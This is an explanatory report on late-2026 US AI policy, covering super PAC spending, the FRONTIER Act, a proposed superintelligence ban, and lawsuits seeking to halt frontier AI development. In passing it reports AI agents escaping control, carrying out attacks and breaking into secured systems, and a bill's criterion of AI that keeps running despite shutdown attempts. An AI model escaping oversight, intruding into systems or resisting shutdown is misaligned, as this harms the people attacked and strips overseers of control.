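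A donation does not guarantee a politician's support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. It also backed Jay Obernolte's primary campaign, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Obernolte is the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which would limit state laws, as Leading the Future wants, but would also impose audits on developers.

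In exit polls, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Pollsters asked about the two together, and many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. More than 40 local votes restricted data centres. Such restrictions would slow frontier AI a little if enough cities adopted them, but none of the votes concerned how developers train models.

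### What the new Congress can do

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override him. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes Trump as writing recently that he was "100% in favor" of superintelligence.

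The FRONTIER Act has the best prospects of the broad safety bills because it has sponsors from both parties. It would require developers to report incidents, assess their models and accept independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers.

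The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting its clause on state laws so that the federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. She also wants developers to disclose their work on recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits. Obernolte hasn't agreed to these changes, so the bill could lose the Republican support that makes it promising. Amodei's five principles would also let states go further in most areas, although Anthropic's support might not bring any Republican votes.

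A few members of Congress want to go much further. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency could protect the public. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that the bill defines superintelligence partly by the ability to accelerate AI research, break into secured systems and keep running despite attempts to shut it down. According to METR, existing models already accelerate AI research, and OpenAI's agents broke into secured systems in July. Depending on how the bill combines its criteria, it might therefore cover models that companies already use, as well as the far more capable systems that most people mean by superintelligence.

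In December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to halt all frontier AI development, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The pause letter's demand is now a bill with a public campaign behind it, though the bill has almost no chance of becoming law while Trump can veto it.

Hearings are much more likely. A committee can demand documents without the president's consent, and a company that has redacted its evidence for METR would find it harder to refuse a subpoena. National Law Review also gives narrower bipartisan bills, such as those on chip exports and children's online safety, a good chance of passing. New export controls would please supporters of pacing who want a longer lead over China, but would not slow any American developer.

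### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November, four non-profit groups asked a court in San Francisco to block Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which bars activities that harm the public's health or comfort. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* says the complaint cites the attacks by escaped agents and the companies' own warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes the complaint's claim that there is "no reliable method to control" the companies' systems.

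Using Amodei's and Musk's warnings against them in court is clever, because a company can't easily call a danger imaginary after its chief executive has described it. But a judge would be asked to halt an entire industry largely over harm that hasn't happened yet, and would probably say that decision belongs to legislators. A proposed class action made a similar request in June 2023, asking a federal court to freeze OpenAI's commercial work until it had better safeguards, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. No court ordered the freeze.

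Narrower requests have a better chance in court. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, in a lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October and want it to stop building self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. These cases are based on alleged injuries to particular people, which courts are used to judging, but a chatbot's advice to a teenager is only weakly connected to research on self-improvement. After Florida filed its request, OpenAI told reporters that it had already paused training its most capable models. It had announced the pause as a response to its own agents' behaviour, so the timing doesn't show that the lawsuit caused it.

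### Whose influence is best documented

The companies that wrote safety frameworks have the strongest evidence of influence on laws now in force. Anthropic published a framework with capability thresholds in 2023, its rivals copied the idea, and both California and the EU now require something similar. New York's governor then named California's law as her model. Public documents record every one of these steps, and no rival claim of influence has such a complete record over as long a period.

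They succeeded partly because they asked little of lawmakers. SB 53 mostly requires companies to do what the leading ones were already doing, and bills that would have banned the release of dangerous models failed or lost that clause. Safety advocates raised much of the alarm that got legislators interested, and some of them helped draft the rules, but no law includes their central demand, a halt. Accelerationists got direct results with the repeal of Biden's order and the defeat of Utah's bill. But nearly all of their gains depend on who is president, and a later president could reverse Trump's orders as quickly as Trump reversed Biden's.
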